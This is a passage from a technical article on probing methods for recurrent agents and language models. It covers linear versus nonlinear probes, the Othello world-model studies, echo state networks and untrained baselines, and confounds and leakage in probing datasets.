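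*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates two claims that the linear representation hypothesis tends to combine, that a network stores features linearly and that a linear probe can read them. The one-unit onion stores the two tokens linearly in the sense that its value is a weighted sum of them, but no weighted sum recovers the second token from that value. The paper also notes that each neuron in a network's next layer is a linear probe. The same is true of a GRU's gates and candidate units.

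So a linear probe suits questions about a linear policy head, but other parts of the agent call for other probes:

- If the policy head has a hidden layer of its own, use a small neural network with a hidden layer of the same width.
- For what the next update could extract, a network with one hidden layer is again a reasonable match, though a generous one, because the update has to do other work with the same units.

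Boosted trees are useful for testing whether the hidden state contains the information. If the trees succeed and all of these probes fail, the agent may still extract the information over several steps, as the small GRUs did, but showing that it does requires further evidence.

### Do flexible probes usually win?

Few studies compare tree-based and linear probes on recurrent agents, so most of the evidence comes from language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of ordinary probe, including logistic regression, XGBoost and small neural networks, as a strong baseline for a newer method. Each probe took as input the last-token activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. Across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, logistic regression most often had the highest test AUC.

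These probes had at most 1,024 training examples per task, which favours simple models. The XGBoost probes were also much shallower than those in iSEE, with trees two to five levels deep instead of ten. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that trees are the safer default when data are scarce. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) reports a similar result for recordings from animals' brains, where logistic regression matched or beat random forests, which also combine many trees and tended to overfit.

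Boosted trees have outperformed linear probes elsewhere. In DistilBERT, a small language model, they made 9% to 54% fewer errors than logistic regression at identifying a word's grammatical role, depending on the size and difficulty of the dataset. These figures are for the best of 15 kinds of boosted trees in each setting, so they somewhat overstate the trees' advantage. The trees were also given a different input, the layer's output multiplied by a weight matrix from one of the model's feed-forward blocks. On the layer's output itself, they did about as well as logistic regression.

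Multiplying by a matrix adds no information and gives a linear probe no new boundaries to draw, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is still a weighted sum. The multiplication helps trees because they split on one coordinate at a time, and the new coordinates happened to line up better with grammar. Many of the best trees had only one split, so they could not combine coordinates as the tree in the corridor did. Their advantage came at least partly from together putting several cut-offs on the same coordinate. A tree's lead over a linear probe therefore doesn't always mean that the network stores a concept in combinations of units.

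A flexible probe sometimes succeeds because it has memorised the answers, which selectivity is meant to detect. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives a clear example from six language models. In a task where simpler readouts had failed, a small neural network put the right colour of an object among its ten best guesses 82% to 88% of the time. It scored 88% to 99% on a control with fixed random labels.

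Flexible maps can cause the same problem in interventions. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes tests that translate activations into concepts, swap a concept and check the network's output. With nonlinear maps, the tests gave near-perfect results throughout training, while results with linear maps followed the network's own performance more closely. The paper could not formally justify trusting the linear maps, although this result seems to favor them, and even they sometimes scored higher than the network itself. The onion edit is less open to this objection because it can only add one fixed vector per token and adjust its scale by a simple formula.

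### When the probe's input creates the gap

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, report one of the largest gaps between flexible and linear probes for an agent. Their agent is a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, that sees a whole grid world as text and moves through it towards a goal. They trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. A small neural network identified about 70% of cells correctly. Its accuracy was highest, at 75.7%, on 11 × 11 grids, where a linear probe identified only 39.1%. They suggest that the model encodes the environment nonlinearly.

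The design of the probe may explain much of this gap. Its input was the activation $a$ together with the coordinates $(x, y)$ of the cell in question, and its output was the cell's type, such as wall, open or agent. For each type $k$, a linear probe computes

$$\text{score}_k = u_k \cdot a + p_k x + q_k y + d_k.$$

In the linear probe, the activation adds the same amount to every cell's score. When the agent moves, the probe can raise or lower its "agent" score everywhere at once, but it can't move the peak. Even if one unit held the agent's exact column, the probe would have to check whether that number equals $x$. A weighted sum can't do that, so the linear probe would have failed however the model stored the map.

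The study's other results fit this explanation. When Arghal and colleagues probed for distance to the goal, which requires no cell coordinates, the linear probe had an R² of 0.42 before the model reasoned about its move and 0.47 after. The neural network had an R² of 0.40 before and 0.36 after, although its average error was slightly smaller. A fairer linear probe for the map would have separate weights for each cell, so that each cell could depend on the activation in its own way.

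### The Othello model and the choice of label

Studies of a model trained on the board game Othello used separate probe weights for each square and still found a large gap between linear and nonlinear probes. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, which is not a recurrent network, to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without being given the board. They then probed its activations for whether each square was black, white or empty. The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, while a small neural network's fell to 1.7%. On an untrained copy of the model, the neural network's error was about 25%, so it could not work out the board from just any activations that preserved the moves. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board nonlinearly.

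In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the same model with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by its colour.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 75.0% |
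| Small neural network | black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's turn. Colour is therefore the product of two signs, like "door ahead" in the corridor. If the activations hold "mine or yours" and whose turn it is, a neural network probe can combine them into a colour, but a linear probe can't. The linear probe's 75% accuracy fits this explanation well. About 53% of the squares were empty, so a probe that always recognised empty squares and guessed the colour of the rest would be right about 76% of the time.

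Relabelling could make the hypothesis impossible to refute, since almost any gap will disappear if the researcher may redefine the concept until a linear probe succeeds. The new label therefore needs some support besides the probe's score. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) repeated the result with linear probes, at 90.8% to 99.5% accuracy depending on the layer, and also gives a reason to expect the new label. The rules for legal moves depend only on which discs are yours and which are your opponent's, so a network can predict those moves without representing colour.

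The other support comes from interventions. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 without the intervention to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the more complicated edits that Li and colleagues had made with their nonlinear probe.

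A navigation agent could easily produce the same kind of gap. Suppose it moves along a north–south corridor and its hidden state encodes "the goal is ahead of me" and "I am facing north", each along its own linear direction. A researcher who labels the data from a map will probably ask whether the goal is to the north. The answer is yes when the goal is ahead and the agent faces north, or when the goal is behind and the agent faces south, so boosted trees will succeed and a linear probe will fail. It would be wrong to conclude that the agent stores the goal's location nonlinearly. Labels defined from the agent's point of view are worth trying before reporting a nonlinear code, especially since most simulators supply positions in map coordinates.

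Nanda and colleagues doubt that there is always a fact about which label is the natural one. They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that a claim about linear representation is well defined only once the researcher has specified the model, the location in it, the definition of the feature and the dataset. For a recurrent agent, the location should include the time step, because one update can turn a code that no linear probe can read into one that a linear probe can read.

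## What would an untrained recurrent network score?

Probes can often decode a concept from a recurrent network whose weights are still random, because such a network retains information about its recent inputs, often in a form that a linear probe can read. Dwivedi and colleagues found this for reachability in their point-navigation networks. For Wijmans and colleagues' sighted agent, floor plans decoded from the untrained memory were even better than those decoded from the trained memory on one of two scores.

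### Echoes of the input

Jaeger (2001), in *The "echo state" approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks*, turned this property into a way of building useful networks. The hidden state of an *echo state network* follows

$$h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + V o_t),$$

where $W$ and $V$ are random and stay that way. The only training is a linear regression from the hidden state to the desired output. This is also how a linear probe works, so every successful echo state network is an example of a linear probe doing well on an untrained network.

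The name comes from Jaeger's description of the hidden state as an "echo" of the input history. Each input enters the units in a random mixture, and every later update mixes it again, so inputs from different times end up in different combinations of units. In a network with two units and no tanh, for example, the units might hold

$$h^{(1)} = 0.8\,o_t + 0.3\,o_{t-1}, \qquad h^{(2)} = 0.6\,o_t - 0.5\,o_{t-1},$$

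if older inputs are too faint to matter. Then $0.6\,h^{(1)} - 0.8\,h^{(2)}$ equals $0.58\,o_{t-1}$, so a linear probe can recover the previous input exactly, although nobody designed the network to store it.

White, Lee and Sompolinsky (2004), in *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks*, derived a general rule for such linear networks. The network receives a stream of independent random numbers, and a separate linear probe is trained to recover each input, from the current one back through the earlier ones. Without noise, the probes' R² scores add up to exactly the number of units, whatever the recurrent weights, as long as the activity doesn't grow without limit. Training can change which inputs the probes recover best, but it can't raise the total.

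Because of the tanh, the units also hold nonlinear functions of the inputs. Jaeger drove a random network of 100 units with a sine wave and fitted a weighted sum of the units to half the seventh power of that wave. The mean squared error on new data was about $4 \times 10^{-15}$. This target depends only on the current input, so the example demonstrates nonlinearity more than memory. *Reservoir Computing Approaches to Recurrent Neural Network Training* (Lukoševičius and Jaeger, 2009) compares the random network to the feature expansions in other machine learning methods, which turn a few inputs into many nonlinear features for a linear model to use.

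### How long the echo lasts

The method works only if the effects of old inputs and of the starting state die away, which Jaeger calls the echo state property. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) informally describes a closely related condition, *fading memory*, in which the influence of older inputs on the present state shrinks exponentially.

The scale of the recurrent weights largely determines how fast the echo fades. Researchers usually measure this scale by the spectral radius, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $W$. In a linear network, the slowest-fading pattern of activity shrinks by this factor at each step. Lukoševičius and Jaeger recommend a value close to 1 for tasks that need a long memory and a smaller one for tasks where old inputs would interfere.

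They also warn against treating 1 as a strict limit. Jaeger gives the example of a single tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 2. With no input, the unit settles at a positive or negative value depending on its starting state, so the effect of that state never fades. With inputs between 3 and 4, the effect does fade, because the tanh is nearly flat there and the old state hardly affects the new one.

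White and colleagues show that the scale can be too small or too large. With a factor of 0.5 per step, an input from 20 steps ago has shrunk to about a millionth of its original size. A probe would need weights of around a million to read it, and a little noise would obscure it. With a factor too close to 1, very old inputs persist and interfere with recent ones. In a random network with 400 units and slight noise, memory was longest at a factor of about 0.99.

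These results make the choice of initial weights important for an untrained baseline, especially with gated networks. *Scalable Online Recurrent Learning Using Columnar Neural Networks* (2021) measured how fast untrained GRUs and LSTMs forget, using 50 units and PyTorch's default initial weights. Every hidden unit started at 1, and the network then received only zeros as input. Without bias terms, the hidden state was close to zero within five steps. The gates of an untrained network sit near 0.5, so roughly half of the old state disappears at each step. Training can open the gates and make the memory last much longer.

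### Networks trained to predict reward

*Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) compares trained and untrained networks unusually thoroughly. The trained GRUs learned to predict reward by reinforcement learning but chose no actions. Their tasks came from experiments with mice. An odour is followed by a reward 6 to 14 time steps later, and at least ten more steps pass before the next odour. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it is missing on 10% of trials, with no signal to the network that it has been left out.

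At each step the network receives two numbers, one for the odour and one for the reward. It learns to output the *value*, which is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Hennig and colleagues could calculate the exact belief state, a list of 25 probabilities, 14 for the steps spent waiting for a reward and 11 for the interval between trials. In Task 2, the probability that no reward is coming is 10% when the odour appears, about 21% after ten steps without a reward, and 100% after fourteen.

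They trained 12 networks with 50 units on each task, without giving them the belief state. They then fitted a linear regression on one session of 1,000 trials to predict the 25 probabilities from the hidden units, and tested it on another session.

| | R² before training | R² after training |
|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Task 2 | 0.41 | 0.67 |

The untrained networks already reached about three fifths of the trained score. Training still raised the score substantially, and the training target doesn't trivially explain the increase, since value is a single number at each step and the belief state has 25. Hennig and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict the true state of the task. Its score on trained networks was close to the best possible, which is the score obtained from the exact beliefs, and much higher than its score on untrained networks.

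The untrained networks do so well partly because the belief state in these tasks depends on two things: whether the last event was an odour or a reward, and how many steps ago it happened. A network's memory can supply both if the traces of the two events pass through different enough states as they fade. The untrained GRUs probably struggled mainly because their traces faded too soon. Hennig and colleagues used PyTorch's default weights, with which much of a trace would be gone within about five steps, before the earliest possible reward.

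They tested this kind of explanation by building untrained networks with longer memories. They replaced the GRU's recurrent weights with a random orthogonal matrix, which preserves the length of any vector, and multiplied the matrix by a gain. They trained only the weights of the value output. For a range of gains, these networks estimated value nearly as well as fully trained ones, and linear readouts of the networks could recover the beliefs and the true states. The best results came with a gain of 1.9.

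A gain that high sounds as if it should make the activity explode, but the gates hold it back. Near rest, both gates are at one half. The reset gate halves the recurrent input to the candidate, and the update gate then mixes the candidate equally with the old state. With a gain of $g$, a small disturbance therefore keeps at most

$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \times g$$

of its size at each step. That is 72.5% for a gain of 0.9 and 97.5% for a gain of 1.9. After 20 steps, the first leaves less than 0.2% and the second up to 60%. A researcher who had compared the trained networks only with default weights would have overestimated how much a linear readout of the beliefs depends on training.

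Trained GRUs with only 2 units estimated value well, but beliefs were much harder to decode from them than from larger networks. A belief-like code is therefore unnecessary for predicting reward in this task, as Leeftink and colleagues' view of memory would suggest. The score was low partly, though, because weighted sums of two units can't produce 25 probabilities that vary independently, however much the units encode. Boosted trees might have recovered more, but Hennig and colleagues chose linear regression to avoid overstating how closely the hidden states resemble beliefs.

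### How long the network takes to settle

Their third test, which doesn't use a probe, looks for a *fixed point*, a hidden state that stays the same as long as nothing happens. The belief state has one during the wait for the next odour. Once the minimum interval has passed, an odour is equally likely at every step, so another empty step gives no reason to change the belief.

Hennig and colleagues started each network at its fixed point, gave it an odour, and counted the steps until its activity returned to within a small distance of the fixed point. They called this count the network's odour memory and measured its reward memory the same way. In Task 2, the belief returns to rest about 15 steps after an odour, when the last possible reward time has passed, and about 10 steps after a reward. A network with belief-like dynamics should therefore have a longer odour memory than reward memory.

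Every trained network took a different amount of time to settle after an odour than after a reward. The untrained networks with a gain of 1.9 took around 200 steps after either event, with no difference on average. Their decoding scores had been similar to those of the trained networks because a readout has many weights to fit and can use any distinct patterns of activity left by the two events, even ones that last far too long. Measuring settling time requires no fitted weights. In a random network, the same recurrent weights determine how fast the activity fades after both events, and nothing in those weights distinguishes an odour from a reward.

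Odour memory also differed by training task, lasting longer in every Task 1 network than in any Task 2 network. In Task 1, a reward follows every odour, so training doesn't push the network's state to settle after the fourteenth step.

However, this measure is better evidence of training on the task than of beliefs. Hennig and colleagues found the same difference in trained networks of every size, including those with 2 units, from which beliefs were hard to decode. To predict value, a network has to respond differently after an odour for about as long as the belief does. The measure also compares only two durations, so a random network could pass by luck. The result is convincing because it was consistent across all the trained networks.

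Counting fixed points alone can also miss a network's memory. In another of their tasks, the reward was small or large for five trials at a time, so the network had to remember the current size between trials. An example network seemed to have two resting points, one for each size. Only one was a true fixed point, and after long enough without input, the activity drifted towards it from the other. But the activity for the two sizes stayed distinct through the longest gaps in the training data, about 65 steps, so the memory lasted as long as the task required.

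### Random sentence encoders and student models

Language researchers had already found that random recurrent networks could be hard to beat. In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) passed pre-trained word vectors through random LSTMs and echo state networks, and trained only a logistic regression on the outputs. They compared these with two trained sentence encoders, InferSent, which needs sentence pairs labelled by people, and SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train. Across ten tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, the best random encoder scored on average 1.7 points below InferSent and 0.4 points above SkipThought. The comparison with SkipThought is a little unfair, because SkipThought used older word vectors.

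They also ran probing tasks. The first column of scores below is for an encoder that combines random projections of the word vectors and ignores word order.

| What the probe predicts | Random, no word order | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Sentence length (six classes) | 64.4% | 78.8% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
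| Whether two neighbouring words have been swapped | 49.8% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Whether two clauses have been swapped | 54.1% | 60.3% | 65.8% | 68.9% |

A sentence's tense depends mostly on which words are present, so recurrence adds almost nothing when probing for it. Detecting swapped words depends on word order, and on that task a random recurrent network does much better than random projections and even beats InferSent, a trained encoder. Training tends to help most on tasks that need word order, but above-chance probe accuracy on those tasks does not prove that a network has learned about order.

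Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, found something similar in networks that predict whether a student will answer the next question correctly. On two versions of a dataset from an online tutoring system, a fully trained LSTM had an AUC of 0.81 and 0.82, while an LSTM with random recurrent weights and a trained output layer scored 0.79 on both. On a much larger dataset, the fully trained network scored 0.70 and the random one 0.67. Ding and Larson suggest that most of the LSTM's advantage over older methods comes from spreading the student's history over many dimensions. That seems right for these datasets, though the fully trained network did slightly better in all three comparisons.

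### Choosing and reading the baseline

An untrained baseline shows whether training made a concept easier for this probe to decode. For a fair comparison, both networks must receive the same observations, since an untrained agent choosing its own actions would mostly collide with obstacles and see a different part of the environment. Wijmans and colleagues avoided this by moving the untrained network along the trained agent's routes. It also makes sense to use several random seeds and a range of weight scales. The baseline with default weights shows how far training moved the network from where it started, while the scale with the highest probe accuracy shows how well a probe can do with a generic memory.

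Researchers should also say which parts of the network they randomised. Wieting and Kiela kept trained word vectors, and Voita and Titov did the same when they randomised the upper layers of ELMo. The equivalent for a navigation agent is to keep the trained visual encoder and randomise the GRU, which isolates what training added to the memory. Randomising the encoder as well measures the effect of training as a whole. If probe accuracy is high on both the trained and random networks, description length may be a more sensitive score. Voita and Titov found that it differed greatly between trained and random versions of ELMo.

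An agent can rely on information even when trained and untrained networks differ little in probe accuracy. In Hennig and colleagues' networks with fixed recurrent weights, training changed only the value output. The hidden states for the same inputs were therefore identical before and after training, and the gain over an untrained baseline was exactly zero. Yet the networks' value estimates depended entirely on the echoes in those hidden states. The point-navigation agents in iSEE may likewise rely on information about reachable locations that any random network would have preserved, and training may have adjusted only the policy head to use it.

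A large gain over an untrained network also doesn't show that the trained network needs what the probe finds, since Hennig and colleagues' 2-unit networks predicted reward well without a belief-like code.

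## Which correlations can a probe mistake for the concept?

Training adds information to an agent's hidden state that an untrained network lacks, such as what the agent is about to do and how much reward it expects. If one of these variables correlates with the concept, a probe can score well by decoding this confound instead. An untrained baseline won't expose the confound, because it becomes decodable only with training, as the concept might.

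### Dark corridors before left turns

An agent walks through a maze where the corridor is dark in 90% of the steps before a left turn and 10% of those before a right turn. It turns left and right equally often. A researcher records 1,000 of these steps and trains a linear probe to detect whether the corridor is dark.

| Intended turn | Corridor | Ordinary steps | Balanced steps | Output of a probe that reads the turn |
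|---|---|---|---|---|
| left | dark | 450 | 250 | "dark", correct |
| left | lit | 50 | 250 | "dark", wrong |
| right | dark | 50 | 250 | "lit", wrong |
| right | lit | 450 | 250 | "lit", correct |

If the hidden state holds only the intended turn, the probe scores 90%, even though the agent has no record of the lighting. An action-only baseline, a classifier that receives nothing but the intended turn, exposes the problem by scoring 90% too. For any confound $z$ with a limited number of values, the best accuracy possible from $z$ alone is

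$$\sum_z P(z)\,\max_c P(c \mid z),$$

where $c$ runs over the values of the concept. In the maze this is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9.

The researcher can break the correlation by taking over the controls and steering the agent to other junctions until all four combinations are equally common. The researcher has to balance the turn the agent intends, as shown by the policy head, rather than the turn the researcher forces. A probe that reads only the intended turn is right on half of the balanced steps.

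The hidden state may still contain information about the lighting even if the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. Suppose it also holds a noisy record of the lighting that is correct 80% of the time, whichever way the agent means to turn. In the ordinary episodes the turn is the better clue, so the probe follows the turn whenever the two disagree. It scores 90% on those episodes and 50% on the balanced ones, just as it would without the noisy record. Retraining the probe on some balanced episodes and testing it on others would give 80%. The scores of both the original and the retrained probe are therefore worth reporting.

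### What else goes together with the concept?

An agent's intended action can itself be evidence that the agent tracks the concept. In one of Allchin's tasks, the agent and the environment take turns at random to emit a 0 or a 1, and the agent earns a reward if the final number of 1s is even. If the agent controls the last step, it should emit a 1 exactly when the count so far is odd. A probe for "odd" could be detecting the planned symbol, but the agent can't reliably plan the right symbol without having tracked the count. An action-only baseline that matches the probe is therefore no reason to dismiss the result here. In the maze, a matching baseline is a reason to dismiss it, because the agent turns left to reach its goal and the lighting is incidental. Probing a few steps earlier in Allchin's task would help separate the count from the planned symbol, since neither symbol improves the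 agent's chances before the last step and a good policy's choice need not depend on the count.

The most common confound is probably the current observation, which may explain part of the Capture the Flag and iSEE scores. The test is an observation baseline, which is the same probe trained on everything the agent receives as input at that step, such as its previous action. This baseline is important in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, because the agent sees the whole board. Sometimes the task itself rules out this confound. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, an object near the start determines which way to turn at a distant junction, and the agent sees only a 3 × 3 patch of squares. Halfway down the corridor, the patch should look the same whichever object it was, so a probe that recovers the object there is reading memory.

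A hidden state can also encode the number of steps taken, which partly predicts any concept that becomes more common during an episode, such as "the agent has been in this room before". In one task from the same study, the agent receives ten symbols on a fixed schedule and then has to reproduce them in reverse. Whether it is receiving or reproducing depends only on the step number, so a probe for the current phase might use only that number. A probe for the third symbol couldn't succeed that way. To test whether a probe relies on the step number, one can train a classifier on that number alone, or compare "yes" and "no" steps from the same point in different episodes.

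Many agents also use their memory to estimate value, the future reward they expect. Value usually rises as the agent approaches its target, so it correlates with whether the target is visible and whether it is near. Neuroscientists have the same problem with recordings from animals. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that experiments meant to find neurons representing the value of a particular action could not separate it from other decision variables. For instance, an animal's estimate of the value of going left tends to rise with its probability of going left. Researchers can separate value from distance more easily in a simulator, by halving the reward for reaching the target and leaving the rooms unchanged. If the agent can tell which reward applies, its value estimate should change, but the output of a probe that reads distance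 should stay the same.

If the agent visits the same ten maps repeatedly, its memory may encode which map it is on, based on the wall colours. A probe for "the key is in the north wing" can then learn which maps have the key there. Testing on new episodes on the same maps won't catch this, so the probe has to be tested on maps it wasn't trained on. It helps to include both maps that the agent saw during its own training and maps that it didn't. If the probe succeeds only on the maps the agent had seen, the probe may still detect the concept correctly, and the agent's memory may work less well on unfamiliar maps.

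The last confound is the agent's skill. A good navigator rarely faces a wall except just before turning, and it rarely stands far from the shortest route, so variables that are independent in the maze become correlated in its episodes. Skill also changes the base rates. In Allchin's counting task, the agent controls each step with probability one half. The final count is even 75% of the time with perfect play and 50% with random play, so always answering "even" scores 25 percentage points higher when the agent plays perfectly. A majority-class baseline corrects for the base rates but not for the other correlations. Allchin therefore also trained a probe on episodes of uniformly random play, and Dwivedi and colleagues used human-steered routes for a similar purpose. However, random play may never reach the later parts of a task, and it may reach situations the agent has learned to avoid, so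 it makes sense to report scores on both skilled and random play.

### Near-copies and slow drift

Thousands of time steps can make a probing dataset look much larger than it is. Suppose a researcher has 40 episodes of 500 steps and labels each whole episode "yes" or "no" by coin toss. The hidden state usually contains something specific to its episode, such as a trace of the starting view, so the 20,000 hidden states may form 40 separate clusters. If the researcher trains on a random 80% of the steps, every test step has close neighbours in the training set with the same label. With 512 units, even a linear probe can fit any labels for 40 such clusters, so it could score nearly 100% on the test steps even though the labels are random. If the researcher holds out whole episodes instead, the score drops to about 50%.

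Labeling each episode by coin toss is an easy way to test for leakage. If a probe can predict these random labels on the test set, the split is faulty. Shuffling the labels step by step would not reveal this fault.

*MotionMEM* (2026), which probes the hidden vectors of robot-control policies, cross-validates over five groups of whole episodes. It chooses the probe's penalty by splitting the training episodes again, so the test episodes have no influence on that choice. It then computes the probe's accuracy within each episode and averages the results, so every episode counts equally. With a plain average over steps, an episode where the agent got stuck for 550 steps would count eleven times as much as one it finished in 50.

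Splitting by episode fixes the leak but doesn't add data. If a concept never changes within an episode and the probe gets 30 of 40 test episodes right, treating their 20,000 steps as independent gives a 95% interval of about 74% to 76%. The real interval, based on 40 episodes, is about 62% to 88%. Resampling whole episodes gives a realistic interval without any formula. If the concept depends on the map and the 40 episodes come from four maps, there are only four independent observations, which is too few for resampling to give a reliable interval.

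Slowly changing variables can mislead a probe even with a clean train-test split. Two quantities that drift independently will often drift in the same direction for a while, which produces false positives in standard significance tests because they assume independent samples. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein showed that even weak correlations over time in neural data can make neurons appear to represent action values. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* warns of the same "nonsense correlations" when recordings drift, and compares its results with those from artificially generated sessions.

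*Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* discusses a related test that pairs neural activity with behaviour from a different session. For an agent, one would pair the hidden states of each episode with the labels of another and retrain the probe. Both series keep their slow changes, but any true link between them is gone. After $K$ such re-pairings with scores $s_1, \ldots, s_K$, the p-value for the real score $s$ is

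$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : s_k \ge s\}}{1 + K}.$$

If the episodes start at the same point in the task, comparing the probe's accuracy with an episode's own labels to its accuracy with another episode's labels also controls for elapsed time, because a probe that only counts steps will do equally well with both.

Another remedy is to decode changes instead of levels. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* does this for both neurons and the recurrent units of reinforcement-learning models, predicting the change in a value from one trial to the next from the change in activity. In the notation for agents, this is

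$$c_{t+1} - c_t = w \cdot (h_{t+1} - h_t) + b.$$

Differencing removes most of the shared drift, but it is a poor choice for a concept like "the door is open", which might change once in an episode, because nearly all its differences would be zero.

### What does the memory add?

Subtracting the observation baseline's score from the probe's can hide part of what the memory adds, so *Conditional probing* gives the probe both inputs together. In ELMo, subtraction gave the first LSTM layer 0.20 bits more usable information about a word's part of speech than the word's context-free vector, and the second layer 0.16 bits more. When the probe received the context-free vector together with each layer, the gains were 0.22 and 0.20 bits. Much of the second layer's apparent loss was information that the baseline already had. Subtraction would also undervalue a memory that drops whatever the camera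 is showing, though dropping it may be a sensible use of 512 units.

The baseline can include several confounds at once. Let $b_t$ contain the observation, the action probabilities, the step number and the value estimate. The memory's contribution is then the drop in the probe's lowest achievable loss when it receives $h_t$ as well as $b_t$. For the maze agent with the noisy record, knowing the turn leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about the lighting, and knowing the hidden state as well leaves 0.364. The hidden state therefore adds 0.105 bits, but comparing accuracies would not show this gain because accuracy is 90% either way.

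A linear probe extracts little from raw pixels, so the hidden state may appear to add information when the agent's visual encoder has only made the current image easier to read. Including the encoder's output in $b_t$ prevents this. But if $b_t$ includes anything the agent could only have computed from the concept, such as the planned symbol in the last step of Allchin's counting task, the calculation will remove the information the researcher is looking for.

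The baseline's accuracy matters too. *Excess Separability* tests whether a language model's activations reveal that it saw certain texts in training. In one popular dataset, the seen and unseen texts come from different dates, and a classifier that did not use the model told them apart with an accuracy of about 0.856. When both groups came from the same source, its accuracy was close to chance (0.49 to 0.52). A probe's success on the first dataset is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

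Subtracting the classifier's score didn't solve the problem. The study tested whether the best layer's lead over the baseline was significant in simulations with 96-dimensional activations and no signal to find.

| Inputs to the baseline | Baseline accuracy | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.652 | 3% |
| 400 | 0.609 | 53% |
| 1,200 | 0.570 | 99% |

The larger baselines had more to learn from the same amount of data, so they learned it less well, which made the activations look better by comparison. The same mistake is easy to make with agents. One frame from the Capture the Flag agent's camera has 21,168 numbers, many more than the agent's memory, and a probe on the pixels could score lower than a probe on the memory for that reason alone. The encoder's output is usually much smaller than the frame, so it makes a fairer baseline here too.

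A baseline score also has estimation error. *Excess Separability* reported one nominally significant result on real models (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once the study accounted for how much its correction varied between random splits. For agents, the simplest way to include this error is to resample episodes and recompute the difference between the probe and baseline scores each time.

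### A ceiling for state tracking

Leeftink and colleagues wanted to know whether a recurrent agent's memory holds the gradient of the value function, meaning how much the expected future cost would change if each state variable changed slightly. Because the gradient depends on the state, a linear probe would predict it fairly well even from a memory that only estimated the state. They therefore used a baseline built from the environment's true state.

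Their agents had to bring an oscillating system to rest while observing only part of its state. The researchers computed the exact gradients along 500 optimal trajectories, fitted linear regressions to predict them, and tested the regressions on held-out trajectories. A regression on the true state predicted the gradient with an R² of 0.870, which they took as the ceiling for a memory that tracks the state perfectly. They recomputed the ceiling for the states each agent visited, so that differences in where the agents went couldn't affect the comparison of their scores.

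| Network | R², trained on reward only | Above or below ceiling | R², with extra training on value gradients | Above or below ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.727 | −0.140 | 0.932 | +0.066 |
| GRU | 0.870 | +0.003 | 0.950 | +0.088 |
| S6 (a state-space model) | 0.909 | +0.049 | 0.920 | +0.060 |

The GRU's score of 0.870 is about what state tracking would produce, judging by the ceiling. Without that comparison, the score would have looked like good evidence that reward teaches an agent value gradients.

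Scores above the ceiling are harder to interpret. The ceiling of 0.870 rests on the assumption that the memory holds the state in linear form. Along an optimal trajectory, the gradient is a function of the state and the time, so a flexible enough model could predict it from those two alone. A memory containing assorted nonlinear functions of the state might therefore beat the ceiling without being organised around value, just as random echo state networks help a linear readout fit nonlinear targets. The excess shows that the gradient is easier to read from the memory than from the state. Running the same regression on untrained networks would show how much of this advantage arises without training.

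### Tests where the shortcut fails

When every combination of concept and confound occurs at least sometimes, a researcher can balance the existing data with weights. Giving each step the weight

$$\omega = \frac{P(c)\,P(z)}{P(c, z)}$$

makes the concept and the confound independent in the weighted data. In the maze, the 900 typical steps get a weight of 0.56 and the 100 exceptions a weight of 5. This has a price, since the 1,000 weighted steps are worth only about 360 unweighted ones, even before allowing for similarity between neighbours. If corridors were *always* dark before a left turn, there would be no exceptions to weight, and only new data could help.

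A simulator can supply better data than weighting can. The researcher replays an episode with the same actions but with the lights reversed in one corridor. Ten steps later, when the agent is somewhere that looks the same in both versions, the researcher compares the two hidden states. The observation, the map, the step number and the past actions all match. If a probe can distinguish the versions on new pairs, the hidden state must contain some trace of the lighting, although an untrained network's hidden state might contain one too.

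In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) used an image network to show how much an ordinary test set can overstate a probe's ability to detect a concept. They first trained linear probes for 148 concepts, such as "horse", using 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without. For "horse", they then collected horseless pictures that the probe had wrongly labelled "horse" and trained a second probe to separate these from other horseless pictures, so the second probe never saw a horse in training. Such probes averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the actual concepts, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing.

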